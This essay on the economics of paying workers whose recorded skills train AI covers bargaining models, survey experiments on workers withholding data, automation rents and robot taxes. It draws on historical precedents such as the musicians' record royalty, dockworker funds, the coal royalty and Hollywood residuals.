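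The model leaves out conflict inside the union, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Suppose one of the three workers is a star with θ = 160, and the AI copies the best worker at three-quarters of her level, so its quality is 120. Without recording, the star earns 80 and the others earn 50 each. Under collective ownership, total output is 400 and the union gets 200. An equal split gives each member about 67, which raises the ordinary workers' pay but cuts the pay of the star, whose skills the AI copied. A different split, such as 84 for the star and 58 for each of the others, would leave everyone better off, but the union has to agree on it. If the star sold alone and her colleagues sold their own recordings, she would earn only 62.50. Unless the union's split gives her at least 80, she would be better off if nobody recorded.

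Lecture slides on *collective bargaining over data* list similar limits for groups of consumers. Differences among members can restrict how the group shares the gains, and a buyer can weaken the group's position by dividing it. Whether real unions and cooperatives could hold such a group together is a separate question.

### What workers do when they find out

The experiment in the 2025 draft, which its authors marked as preliminary, tested whether workers become less willing to share their records once they know the records can train AI. They recruited 1,039 full-time workers in the United States through Prolific, a paid online survey platform. Each worker watched one of two videos, about two minutes long. Both described AI handling customer calls, expense reports and slide decks, but only one explained that such systems can learn from recordings of people doing those tasks.

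Workers who saw the version of the video about recordings answered 1.5 of three test questions about how AI systems learn correctly on average, against 1.0 in the other group. They were also less willing to share their know-how with their employer. An index of five kinds of refusal, such as declining to document their work or hand over personal AI prompts, was 35 percent higher in this group, but only one of the five differences was significant on its own at the 5 percent level. These workers were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored channels, but that difference was not statistically significant.

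These answers concern what people say they would do at work. To get closer to a real decision, the economists asked about surveys, which their participants take for money and which AI developers are also trying to automate. They asked how much participants would want for a 100-minute survey that would help to build an AI survey-taker. People who had seen the video about recordings asked for $13 more, though this difference was not significant either. Among participants who also read a reminder that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high, the difference was $4. The estimates are noisy, but the smaller difference fits the model's prediction that knowing what data are worth does not help much when somebody else will sell.

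Participants who saw the video about recordings also gave their views on three policies. The most popular was a right to sell their own data individually. Support for it was about 70 percent according to the draft's text and 63.8 percent according to its chart. In the chart, 46 percent supported collective ownership and almost as many supported a ban on using work data for AI. Collective ownership drew the most opposition, at 16.6 percent. In the model, the workers' favourite policy can leave all of them worse off than a ban would. However, 69 percent would not accept any pay cut for a policy they liked, and almost 10 percent would take a cut of at least a tenth in return for individual ownership.

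By March 2026 the paper had a new experiment with a stronger result. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 971 Prolific participants watched similar videos and were then offered a $10 bonus for the data from surveys they had already taken. Among those who knew about AI training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. With about 485 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of 16 percentage points. The informed group was also less willing to take future surveys at the existing rate. In the 2025 draft's experiment, participants were asked to let that day's answers be used without payment, and the difference was only 3 percent, which was barely significant.

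The paper's description of its evidence also changed. The 2025 abstract says that workers adjust what they share when they learn about AI training. The later abstract, in *Labor as Capital* (2026), a seminar notice from the University of Toronto's industrial relations centre (CIRHR), makes the narrower claim that workers believe they have valuable knowledge their employers have not written down, and that they can choose how much of it to share. The conclusions about ownership are the same in both.

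The $10 offer is the best evidence so far that workers withhold data when they understand its use, but it only covers survey-taking, which is a sideline for these people. Refusing the offer costs them $10 and takes no effort, whereas a support agent who hides her methods risks a bad review. The 2025 participants were also unusual, since 72 percent managed somebody and those on a salary earned $86,502 on average. Even so, 59 percent of the informed group in 2026 took the money. They may not care, or they may expect everyone else to sell anyway. In the model, that expectation is enough to keep the price low.

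### Prices when one person's data reveal another's

Economists found a similar problem in consumer data before they applied it to work. In *Too Much Data*, Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who proposed giving workers property in their expertise, and three co-authors showed that prices collapse when people resemble each other. Say Ana would want $10 to let a company learn certain facts about her, but data about Ben, who is similar, already reveal 80 percent of them. Once Ben has sold his data, Ana will sell hers for $2, because only $2 worth of her privacy is left to protect. The same is true for Ben once Ana has sold. The company pays $4 in all for information that the two would otherwise have wanted $20 to reveal.

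Similarity between sellers lowers the minimum price a seller will accept in this consumer case and the maximum price a buyer will pay in the workplace model. A recorded worker can face both effects, because her colleagues' recordings make hers less useful to the employer and leave her with less to protect by refusing to sell. Low prices for work recordings are therefore poor evidence that the recordings are worth little or that workers don't mind selling them.

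Many buyers can also use the same data at once, which is not true of labour. A tailor can sew for only one factory at a time, but any number of companies can train on a video of her hands. Jones and Tonetti (2018), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that sharing data across firms may bring large gains to society for this reason. A worker who accepts a buyout therefore gives up every later sale as well as the first.

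The same property also harms workers who were never recorded. If the firm in the example sells its weak AI to a competitor with three similar workers, their wages fall from 50 to 20 too. A union at the first firm could have stopped the sale or charged for it, but it would have had no duty to share the money with the competitor's staff.

Jones and Tonetti favour individual ownership, at least for consumers. In their model, people who own their data take their own privacy into account and sell the data to many firms, and the result is close to the best possible. But a shopper in that model gives up only her own privacy, while a support agent who sells recordings of her calls also lowers her colleagues' wages.

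Collective ownership has its own drawback, because a group that controls all the records in an occupation is a monopoly. *Data and Inequality* (2026) studies a single seller of data that help firms to forecast. Wages rise as more firms get access if machines and labour are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. But when they are strong complements, the most realistic case according to the paper, the seller earns more by keeping some firms out, and workers can lose. Forecasting data are not recordings of skill, and a workers' group would presumably care about wages, unlike a commercial seller. Still, it would care most about its own members' wages, and the firms it shut out would employ other people.

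The price of recordings also depends on their quality. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models an AI that learns from workers' past actions while those workers use AI themselves. Relying on AI makes them more productive now but can slow their skill growth and lower the quality of the data that future systems learn from. Workers in this model use AI too much because the damage to the shared data does not fall on them. An employer that paid more for recordings of unaided work would give them a reason to keep practising. But a worker who bargains alone could not collect that premium either if her colleagues could supply the same recordings.

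## How large is the gain from automation, and who holds it?

Workers who bargain together can win a share of the gain from automation only if there is a gain and somebody still holds it. The *automation rent* is what remains of the gain after paying for the machine and its running costs. It can be much smaller than the wages the machine replaces, and it tends to move from one holder to another.

An imaginary support centre has 100 agents, each of whom costs the employer $40,000 a year. An AI system takes over all their calls, saving the employer $4 million a year in wages. The system costs $0.3 million in computing and maintenance, the ten supervisors who check its work cost $0.6 million, and its mistakes cost another $0.6 million in refunds and lost customers.

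automation rent = wages saved − running cost − supervision − errors = 4.0 − 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.6 = $2.5 million

The AI developer will sell the system for more than it costs. If it charges the employer $0.8 million a year, it keeps $0.5 million of the rent and the employer keeps $2 million. That division lasts only until competitors respond. The table shows, in millions of dollars, three ways the $2.5 million might end up divided.

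| Who holds the rent | One employer automates first | Employers and developers all have rivals | Only one developer can supply the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| AI developer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Customers | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |

When support companies can all buy similar AI, they undercut each other until prices approach the lower cost of providing support, and customers get nearly all of the gain. A developer without rivals can raise its price until employers barely gain from using the system, which leaves them little savings to pass on.

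A 20 percent charge on the employer's gain would raise $400,000 in the first case, or $4,000 for each former agent. Once rivals have caught up, it would raise $40,000, or $400 each. A charge on every call the AI handles would still bring in money then, because all the rivals would pay it and add it to their prices, so customers would give back part of their gain.

### How fast the gain moves

Indian IT companies, which run software and support for businesses abroad, are already losing much of the gain to their clients. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that clients increasingly reopen contracts before the renewal date because AI has reduced the time and staff the work needs. The brokerage Kotak estimated in August that the productivity gains were going straight to clients and would cut the industry's revenue by 3 to 3.5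 percent a year until the 2028 financial year, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *मुनाफे की जगह नुकसान* (2026). Nomura estimates a cut of 3 to 4 percent for the year to March 2027 but thinks the pressure could begin to ease within two to three quarters, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026).

The large Indian IT companies still reported operating margins of about 16 percent in the spring quarter, according to ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026). That figure covers all their work, so it is poor evidence about who kept the savings from AI. Their clients are also companies, and nobody has shown how much of the savings those clients pass on to the public.

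Some suppliers are trying to keep part of the gain. Jorge Amar, who runs the call-centre operator TP, said clients increasingly discuss contracts that pay TP out of the revenue it brings in or the costs it saves them (Achar, *Outcome-based AI deals rising*, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis also finds that shared-savings contracts are becoming more common (*The New Outsourcing Equation*, 2026). Under a shared-savings contract, the supplier and the client must agree on how much the automation saved. Workers whose recorded skills train the AI would need the same figure to claim a share, but they are not parties to the contract.

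### Savings that come out of somebody's pay

Part of the $2.5 million may not be a gain to the economy. Some jobs pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer who pays well to keep staff motivated. Economists also call this excess a rent, but *wage premium* is less confusing here.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms automate jobs with a wage premium first. A firm compares the cost of the machine with the wage it pays, so a premium makes automation more attractive. Suppose a job pays $40,000, its holder could earn $30,000 elsewhere, and a machine can do it for $35,000. The firm automates and saves $5,000, while the worker loses $10,000. Together they are $5,000 worse off, because the economy has spent $35,000 on a machine to free up labour worth $30,000 in its next use.

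If the machine costs only $25,000, the firm saves $15,000, of which $10,000 is a transfer from the worker and $5,000 is extra output.

Higher pay for scarce skills or unpleasant work doesn't count as a premium. A support agent may earn more because few people can calm an angry caller. If a machine copies her skill, she can lose as much income as a worker who earned a premium, but the economy gains because the skill becomes plentiful.

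Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, defined by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. They estimated the share of its tasks that each group had lost to automation. To do this, they calculated how much of the fall in labour's share of income in 49 industries was associated with more robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, and assigned that part to the groups that had done each industry's routine work. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the wage scale had lost an estimated 15 to 20 percent of their tasks.

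Next they reasoned that the lowest-paid members of each group earn no premium, so the fall in their wages shows what automation did to the group's basic pay. Any larger fall among higher-paid members is lost premium. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of a group and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. As a check, they looked at jobs with signs of a premium, such as low quit rates and large pay cuts after a layoff, and found that exposed groups had moved out of them.

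On average, the displaced workers had earned about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere. Automation's cost savings raised American productivity by 3 percent over 36 years, but the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that, leaving a net gain of between 0.3 and 1.3 percent.

The estimate assumes that premiums stay fixed, but firms would automate less of this work if threatened workers took pay cuts to keep their jobs. The data also end years before generative AI, and the method assumes that firms automated only routine tasks. The premium in call centres may well be small, since 60 percent of workers leave each year, which suggests the job probably doesn't pay much more than their alternatives. If the 100 agents did earn a 35 percent premium, about $1 million of the $2.5 million would be money they used to earn. If they earned no premium, all of it would be new output.

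A firm can also save money without producing more. In Cullen and colleagues' bargaining model, the weaker AI never did any work, but it let the firm cut wages by 60 percent. That whole saving was a transfer from workers to the firm.

### What companies have saved so far

The most direct evidence on what AI costs compared with the people it replaces comes from Ramp, an American company that handles other firms' card payments and bills. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), by Ramp's director of applied sciences, tracks how much client firms paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and how much they paid OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2021 to 2025. It includes only firms that were buying freelance work in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

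Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that had gone to freelancers, assuming that heavy users had the most reason to try AI. He then compared how spending changed in each group after ChatGPT's launch, controlling for fixed differences between firms and for trends that affected all of them.

By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and their AI share had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that they spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers, although 0.8 divided by 15 is about 5 cents. His estimate for the next group is 30 cents, and he thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

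If so, AI developers collect between 3 and 30 cents of each dollar that freelancers lose, and most of the gain goes first to the firms that used to hire them. But Stevens could not see what firms spent on engineers or computing to run the AI, and he did not count payments to Google or Microsoft. He also could not tell whether the AI did the freelancers' work, since some firms may have dropped it or given it to employees. The heaviest AI users were already spending an unusual amount on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal.

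Savings look far smaller when people keep their jobs and use AI as a tool. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that AI cut the time for 156 work activities by 1.9 percent on average. The largest saving was 11.8 percent, for problem-solving and data analysis, while a few activities, including handling customer complaints, took longer. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment with customer service staff at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, in which AI shortened chats and raised customer ratings. But the researchers found no fall in the number of customers who had to get in touch again, and they found some evidence that the tool disrupted the best agents' work.

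The technology advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more per customer problem solved than an offshore human agent does. That would make the automation rent on such calls negative. This is only a forecast, and Stevens's figures suggest the opposite for freelance work.

Workers can lose their jobs before automation produces any gain to share. In a Gartner survey covered by Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, 31 percent of customer-service leaders had made or planned layoffs related to AI, usually to free up money for AI investment and less often because AI had fully replaced the work. Workers laid off to fund AI investment have a claim based on loss, but there may be no gain yet to pay it from.

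### Is there a case from efficiency as well as fairness?

So far the case for paying workers has been about fairness. If firms automate more than is good for the economy, a charge could also raise total welfare, which should matter even to people who think the workers have no claim to payment.

In standard economic theory, a government that could compensate every loser directly and at no cost should not tax machines. It should let firms use the best technology and pay the losers out of the proceeds. Real governments can't do this, because they tax people on what they earn and don't know who earns less because of a robot.

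In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, the MIT economists Costinot and Werning (2022) calculate the best robot tax for a government that also taxes income. Robots widen the gap between high and low wages, so taxing them narrows the gap and leaves less for the income tax to correct. The formula uses data on how robots have changed pay across the wage scale and needs no theory of how robots replace people. An April 2022 draft gave a tax of 3.78 to 6.42 percent. The published estimate is lower, at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). Werning says people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best tax may also fall as robots spread, since each extra robot then does less to widen inequality.

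These numbers are for industrial robots. AI may be different, because it can copy well-paid work too. If AI lowered high wages more than low ones, the same reasoning could justify a smaller tax or even a subsidy.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models displaced workers who earn little while they retrain or look for work, and whose earnings recover slowly. Banks won't lend them enough against their later income, so a dollar this year is worth much more to them than a dollar in ten years. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. In the model, slowing automation keeps wages higher in the years when workers need them most.

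Their best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls close to zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.8 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent.

Beraja and Zorzi also calculated that helping the displaced workers as much with cash would take about $20,000 for the average affected worker, valued at the start. They consider this too expensive for the government. But cash at the right moment would address the problem directly, and their argument is a good reason to pay displaced workers early, because a royalty spread over 15 years would do little for someone who can't pay the rent now.

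*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) adds a problem that arises only among competing firms. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI. A laid-off worker replaces 30 percent of the lost income, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each automated task then removes $35 of sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $31.50, so all ten automate too much, even judged by their combined profits.

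In this model, a tax of $31.50 per automated task solves the problem, while a tax on profits does nothing, because a firm that keeps 80 percent of its profit still wants the largest profit. The result depends heavily on how quickly workers find new income. If they replaced all the income they lost, the lost sales would disappear. The basic version also holds wages and output fixed, so lower production costs never raise output.

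### Paying for the skill that AI learns from

All of these arguments would apply equally to a machine that engineers designed without watching a worker. Cai, whose model links workers' reliance on AI to the quality of its training data, comes closest to an efficiency case for paying workers because they were recorded.

When the AI does a task in this model, the worker learns a quarter as much as she would by doing it herself, and the record mostly repeats old data. Novices gain the most from AI today, so they hand over nearly all their tasks, remain novices and keep handing them over. This is the *skill trap* in the paper's title.

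Cai fitted the model to observed wage growth and job turnover. If all new workers start with little skill, AI ends up doing 88 percent of the work and the quality of its data falls by almost half. Making the AI twenty times better at processing data hardly helps, because the data contain almost nothing new.

A planner who took the damage into account would reduce AI's share to 39 percent, which would raise welfare by 12.3 percent in the long run. But workers who go back to doing the job themselves produce less while they rebuild their skills. When Cai counts those years, the gain falls to 0.3 percent, or to 1.5 percent if new workers arrive with a mix of skills.

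The planner's solution would in effect pay each worker for the new information her work adds to the shared data. Cai notes that a tax on AI use, heaviest for novices, would have the same effect, and that compulsory hands-on training would be a practical version. These incentives apply only to future work. Paying for existing recordings cannot improve them, but it could help indirectly, since workers who have seen their colleagues get nothing are more likely to hide what they know.

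The model's main weakness is its assumption that AI improves only through workers' data. Cai accepts that AI can learn from its own practice where a system can check the answers, as in formal mathematics, and thinks the argument fits professional judgment best. Customer support is somewhere in between, because the company soon knows whether it solved the customer's problem, so an AI that handles the calls could learn a good deal from its successes and failures.

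### Would a charge slow down useful automation?

A charge that rises with use, such as a royalty on every call a company's AI answers, would lead the company to leave some calls with people even though the AI could handle them more cheaply. A fixed payment for existing recordings would not have this effect, because it doesn't change the cost of the next call. But employers who expect to owe similar payments in future may record less.

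Economists who favour a tax reply that some automation is hardly worth having. The firm that saved $5,000 by ending a $10,000 premium made the economy poorer, so delaying that automation costs nothing. Beraja and Zorzi would slow automation only while workers adjust. Costinot and Werning conclude that technological progress is always welcome, even when governments have limited tools for sharing its benefits. But slowing automation still has a cost, which in Beraja and Zorzi's model falls on other workers and on people who have yet to start work.

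The objection also gets stronger as AI gets cheaper. A firm might pay $100 in wages to people who could earn $74 elsewhere, the 35 percent premium that Acemoglu and Restrepo found. If a machine does the work for $70, the firm saves $30, of which $26 is the workers' lost premium. If AI does it for $10, including supervision and errors, the firm saves $90 and the lost premium is still $26. The transfer from workers to the firm falls from 87 percent of the saving to 29 percent.

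If Stevens's costs are still low once firms count every cost, there will be less reason to slow automation and more money to share with the workers it displaces. That favours a fixed payment over a royalty on use. But an employer that owes a fixed sum while its rivals owe nothing can't add it to its prices, so it would have to pay before competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers.

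## What did earlier workers win when machines took over their work?

An employer has a strong reason to resist a payment that its rivals don't owe. In the mid-twentieth century, several American unions dealt with this problem by making most of an industry pay at once. Musicians won a royalty on records, miners won one on coal, and East Coast dockworkers won one on cargo shipped in containers. Film actors won a payment when their films were shown on television. The musicians are the closest precedent for workers whose recorded skills train AI, because they had made the recordings that put live players out of work.

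### The strike against records

The 1909 Copyright Act gave composers rights when companies reproduced their songs but left out the musicians who performed them, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), which administers part of the musicians' royalty today. But by 1942 their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), had signed up almost every professional instrumentalist in the country, and on August 1 of that year its president, James Petrillo, ordered them to stop making records.

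Petrillo wanted the companies to pay a fee on each record into a fund that would hire unemployed musicians. The companies refused to pay for musicians they had never employed. They could wait because, according to Leiter's 1953 history *The Musicians and Petrillo*, they had stockpiled unreleased recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many discs they could press anyway. The stockpile was their outside option, much like the recordings an employer already owns in Cullen and colleagues' model.

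But the stockpile became dated because it contained none of the new songs. Decca signed in September 1943 and was soon recording nearly all of them. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until the violinist Jascha Heifetz left RCA Victor's exclusive list and signed with Decca, which suggested that other stars would follow. By then Petrillo had turned down President Roosevelt's request to end the ban. In November 1944, 27 months after the ban began, the two companies gave in.

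The fee ran from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to 5 cents on a $2 record, and was 2.5 percent of the price on more expensive records. About 600 companies eventually signed, although six made most of the records. By the end of 1947 they had paid more than $4.5 million into the union's Recording and Transcription Fund. The union gave its local branches $10.43 per member, but less for each member beyond the first 5,000 in the three largest branches. The branches spent the money on musicians' wages for nearly 19,000 free performances, many of them in schools and veterans' hospitals. The $10.43 was about a quarter of the $41.25 a musician earned for a three-hour recording session.

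Radio stations, which Petrillo considered the real culprits, did not pay the fee. They bought only about 1 percent of records, and the fee did not raise record prices, so filling airtime with records cost them no more than before. In 1949 only 301 of more than 2,100 standard stations employed musicians year-round, and Leiter reports a further decline after that.

Congress then outlawed the fund's design with the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which required employers to share control of any welfare fund they paid into and restricted the benefits to their own employees. Petrillo's union ran its fund alone and spent the money on musicians who had never worked for a record company. He called a second ban in January 1948, and by December the two sides had agreed on an arrangement that avoided the law's restrictions. An independent trustee chosen by the companies would spend the royalty on free public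 concerts and could hire musicians from outside the union. Petrillo still kept much of what he wanted. According to Heinl News Service (1949), the trust deed bound the trustee to his geographic formula for dividing money among 640 branches.

Because Taft-Hartley is still in force, an American union of support agents could not simply collect a royalty on AI and share it with agents whom the AI displaced at other companies. It could copy the 1948 trust, but would have to give up formal control of the money.

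### The players who made the records

The royalty compensated musicians for lost work but gave nothing to the people on the recordings. For this reason, a critic in *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016), from the magazine of the musicians' union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, calls Petrillo the recording musicians' enemy.

The quarrel grew when Petrillo diverted other money into the new Music Performance Trust Fund. *For the Record* (Burlingame, 1997), published by the recording musicians' association, tells the story from their side. In 1954 the recording musicians won a 10 percent raise, all of which went to the trust. In June 1955 the union also redirected the $25 each musician received when a studio sold a film to television. Los Angeles musicians lost an estimated $2.5 million in nine months. The trust was paying about $2 million a year to 179,000 people, or $11.60 each, and many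 of them were dentists, shopkeepers or machinists who played occasionally. Petrillo defended the principle of "givin' money to the non-employed".

Musicians in Los Angeles sued over payments that went to a trust. They claimed that the payments were wages they had earned, and that the union had given the money away to win support elsewhere (Traynor 1957, *Atkinson v. Superior Court*). The California Supreme Court decided only that the state's courts could hear the case. In New York, Epstein (1958), in *Rosenbaum v. Melnikoff*, let the trustee's rival suit go ahead and put the trust's income at $6 million to $7 million a year. Burlingame reports that the musicians eventually settled their lawsuits for about $3.5 million.

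Petrillo had also set one charge so high that musicians lost work. From 1951 a producer who wanted union musicians for a filmed television show had to pay the trust 5 percent of the show's whole budget, and pay again for each rerun. On a $50,000 episode that was $2,500 on top of the musicians' wages. By 1955 four-fifths of filmed shows used music recorded in Europe or Mexico instead.

In 1958 the rebels formed their own union and won, by 580 votes to 484, the right to bargain with the film studios. They dropped the 5 percent charge in return for a promise of at least one recording session for every 13 episodes. Within about two years, Burlingame writes, the foreign soundtracks had almost disappeared. The success of a few shows with original scores also helped. The AFM regained the right to bargain with the studios in 1960. It made peace with the rebels in 1961 by agreeing to seek half of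 the record royalty for the musicians who made records, while the other half would still pay for free concerts.

That split was a compromise between payment for loss and payment for contribution, and both halves have survived. The players' half became the Special Payments Fund. Local 802 AFM's *Cracking the Digital Code* (2009) explains that a musician's yearly cheque depends on how many union projects they have recorded over the past five years, so nobody has to work out how much each player contributed to a record's sales.

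Both halves depended on record sales. A label owed the Special Payments Fund about $30,000 for a million CDs by the country singer Carrie Underwood, but only $3,850 for a million downloads of one of her songs. The concert trust received nothing from downloads. Its income exceeded $20 million a year in the early 1980s, enough to help stage 55,000 free performances, according to The New York Sun's *Concert Fund Dries Up*. That income had fallen to $5.4 million by 2002–03, when the Los Angeles Times' *Funder of free concerts hurt by ailing economy, piracy* (2003) reported that the trust was cutting its grants by almost 40 percent. It later fell to $3.4 million. The trust still operates and pledged $150,000 for music scholarships in 2026.

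Session players gained more from a change in the law. Congress required some digital services, such as satellite radio and internet stations, to pay performers for playing their recordings, whether or not the performers belong to a union. In 2020, a joint fund of the AFM and the actors' and singers' union SAG-AFTRA paid $62 million to more than 42,000 session musicians and singers, about $1,500 each on average. The total had risen to a record $91 million by 2023, according to Griffin's *AFM & SAG-AFTRA Fund Distributes Record $91 Million In Royalties* (2023).

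### Two bargains on the docks

In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, gave up its work rules in exchange for money. The rules capped the size of loads, fixed the number of men in a gang and made dockworkers handle some cargo more than once. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change their methods and bring in labour-saving machines. In return, employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million.

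Part of the money guaranteed dockworkers a minimum number of paid hours a week if the new methods cut their work, though not if trade slumped. The rest paid for retirement and other benefits. A man with 25 years on the docks could collect $7,920 when he retired. The employers' risk was small because benefits would shrink in proportion if the fund ran short, and a stoppage that broke the agreement could reduce what they owed by up to $13,650 a day.

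Only "present fully registered" men could draw on the fund. The "B" men, who worked when the fully registered list ran out, received the union's ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but nothing from the fund, according to the encyclopaedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*. The fund also paid nothing to young men who would have found jobs on the docks in 1965 if the old rules had survived.

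A second agreement, with a new employer-paid fund, followed in 1966 and ran until 1971. Containers were spreading quickly by then, and a strike centred on mechanisation closed the ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. The union stayed strong enough to take its share in wages. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* puts average pay for full-time registered workers at $243,000 in 2024, though the employers who publish it have an interest in making workers look well paid.

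East Coast dockworkers, in a separate union called the ILA, won a charge on the new technology itself. A container packed at a factory arrives at the port sealed, so dockworkers no longer stow its contents piece by piece. In 1960 arbitrators awarded a royalty on each ton of cargo in such containers. USMX's *SAGC District Contract 2024-2030*, which covers the union's South Atlantic and Gulf Coast district, still includes a version of it. USMX is the alliance of shipping lines and port employers that negotiates with the ILA. Employers outside the alliance pay 35 cents a ton on conventional ships, for containers of at least 20 feet that union members neither pack nor unpack. The arbitrators set the same rate in 1960, when 35 cents bought about ten times as much.

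The union has been able to renegotiate the rates that the main carriers pay. In 2018 their overall assessment under the main contract rose from $5.10 to $5.45 a ton, according to the Federal Maritime Commission. The union and the employers jointly run the CRCC Fund, which collects the container royalties. The fund's system checks the carriers' tonnage against the port operators' figures and bills each carrier once per voyage, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

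An earlier contract guaranteed payments of at least $211 million a year, according to PortNews' *International Longshoremen's Association releases details of coastwise wage deal*. The union and the employers split any money left after the guaranteed amount and administrative costs. In 2012 the employers put the average payment at about $15,500 a year for each eligible worker.

Eligibility for the container royalty depends on hours worked. For ports from Brownsville, Texas, to Lake Charles, Louisiana, SAGCD-ILA's *WGMA Locals Only* (2021) gives a threshold of 1,200 hours in a contract year, or 30 full weeks. The union won the royalty to make up for work lost to containers, but it goes to people who still have plenty of work. Someone whose hours drop to 900 because of containers gets no royalty.

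### Forty cents a ton

The United Mine Workers won its royalty in May 1946. After a national strike led President Truman to seize the soft-coal mines, the government agreed to pay 5 cents a ton into a welfare fund. The owners took on the obligation when they got their mines back, and by 1952 the rate was 40 cents. The fund paid for pensions and medical care and built ten hospitals in the Appalachian coalfields.

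Critics of the musicians' fund feared that royalties would spread to every industry. According to Leiter, the musicians answered that coal is gone once someone burns it, so miners were not digging themselves out of jobs, while musicians were making records that anybody could play again and again. The distinction is fair, but the miners won anyway. Their leverage came from the country's dependence on coal, so they did not need to have contributed anything to the machines.

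John L. Lewis, the union's president, accepted mechanisation and wanted a small, well-paid workforce. Soft-coal mines employed about 416,000 miners in 1950 and about 169,000 in 1960, while output fell only from 516 million tons to 416 million. A per-ton royalty suits an industry where jobs fall faster than output, because it raises more money for each remaining miner. At 40 cents a ton, the royalty would have come to about $500 per working miner in 1950 and about $980 in 1960, if every mine had paid.

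Many mines did not pay the royalty. Customers were switching to oil and gas, small operators left the union contract or fell behind on payments, and more former miners needed help. In 1960 the fund withdrew medical cards from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and in 1962 from those whose employers had stopped paying. Many of these people lost their medical cover because mechanisation had put them out of work.

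The union's control of the fund also did harm. In 1971 a federal court found that the trustees had left tens of millions of dollars in accounts that earned no interest at a bank the union owned. By 1992 so many coal companies had gone bankrupt or left the industry that Congress required the remaining companies, and many that had left, to pay for retired miners' health care.

### Payment for reuse

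*Residuals* are payments that the company holding the rights to a film or programme makes to the people who worked on it, each time it is rerun or sold to a television network or foreign market. Their purpose resembles that of the musicians' royalty, because a rerun fills an hour that might have gone to a new show with a new cast. Within weeks of the AFM's victory in 1944, Motion Picture Herald (1944) described Hollywood unions' own attempts to collect similar fees. The stage employees' union had asked producers for 5 percent of its members' studio payroll.

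Film actors went on strike in 1960 and won the right to further payments, called residuals, when their films were sold to television. The settlement covered films made from that year on. For films made between 1948 and 1959, their guild instead accepted a single payment of $2.25 million towards a new pension and health plan. Many older actors resented the buyout for decades.

The difference came from the actors' bargaining position. They could refuse to make new films, but the old ones already existed. Today's workers have the same problem with recordings that companies have already collected.

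Residuals are paid to people who contributed to the work being reused, so someone who lost work because a network showed a rerun gets nothing unless they were in it. Residuals also depend on counting reuse, which streaming made difficult because a film that stays in a catalogue is never formally rerun. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over this problem. They won a bonus for shows that at least a fifth of a service's American subscribers watch in the first 90 days, and their union won the right to see the viewing figures.

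### Why some payments lasted

| Payment | Unit | Who paid | Who received it | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record royalty | A record sold | About 600 companies, six of them large | Musicians at free concerts, and later also session players | Downloads and streaming |
| West Coast dock fund | None (a fixed yearly sum) | The port employers' association | Fully registered men | It ended in 1971, after one renewal |
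| Container royalty | A ton of cargo | Shipping lines | Dockworkers with enough hours | Fixed rates lost value to inflation |
| Coal royalty | A ton of coal | Mines under union contract | Miners, retired miners and their families | Fewer tons from mines that paid |
| Residuals | A rerun or sale | Studios and producers | People who worked on the production | Streaming |

All of these payments were won by unions that could stop production or had recently done so. No employer offered one unprompted, and courts and government boards mostly slowed the unions down. In the musicians' dispute, for example, a wartime labour panel recommended against any royalty. The ability to strike also determined what happened later. The West Coast dockworkers' fund wasn't tied to a unit of output and ended in 1971 after one renewal, but the union's members prospered without it because they could still close the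 ports.

Payments tied to a countable unit continued between strikes because nobody had to prove that a particular machine had replaced a particular worker. But they lasted only as long as customers kept buying in that unit. Having few payers also helped. Six companies dominated the record business and a few dozen carriers bring in most containers, so a fund can check their figures. Coal had thousands of mines, and a small operator that stopped paying could undercut those that still paid.

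Registers and hours thresholds made it simple for a fund to decide whom to pay, but they excluded the "B" men, the laid-off miners and the underemployed dockworkers. People who were never hired were not on any list. The concert trust came closest to helping them, because after 1948 it could hire any musician, whether or not they had made recordings. It spent about $11.60 a head, and the recorded musicians nearly broke up the union over the arrangement.

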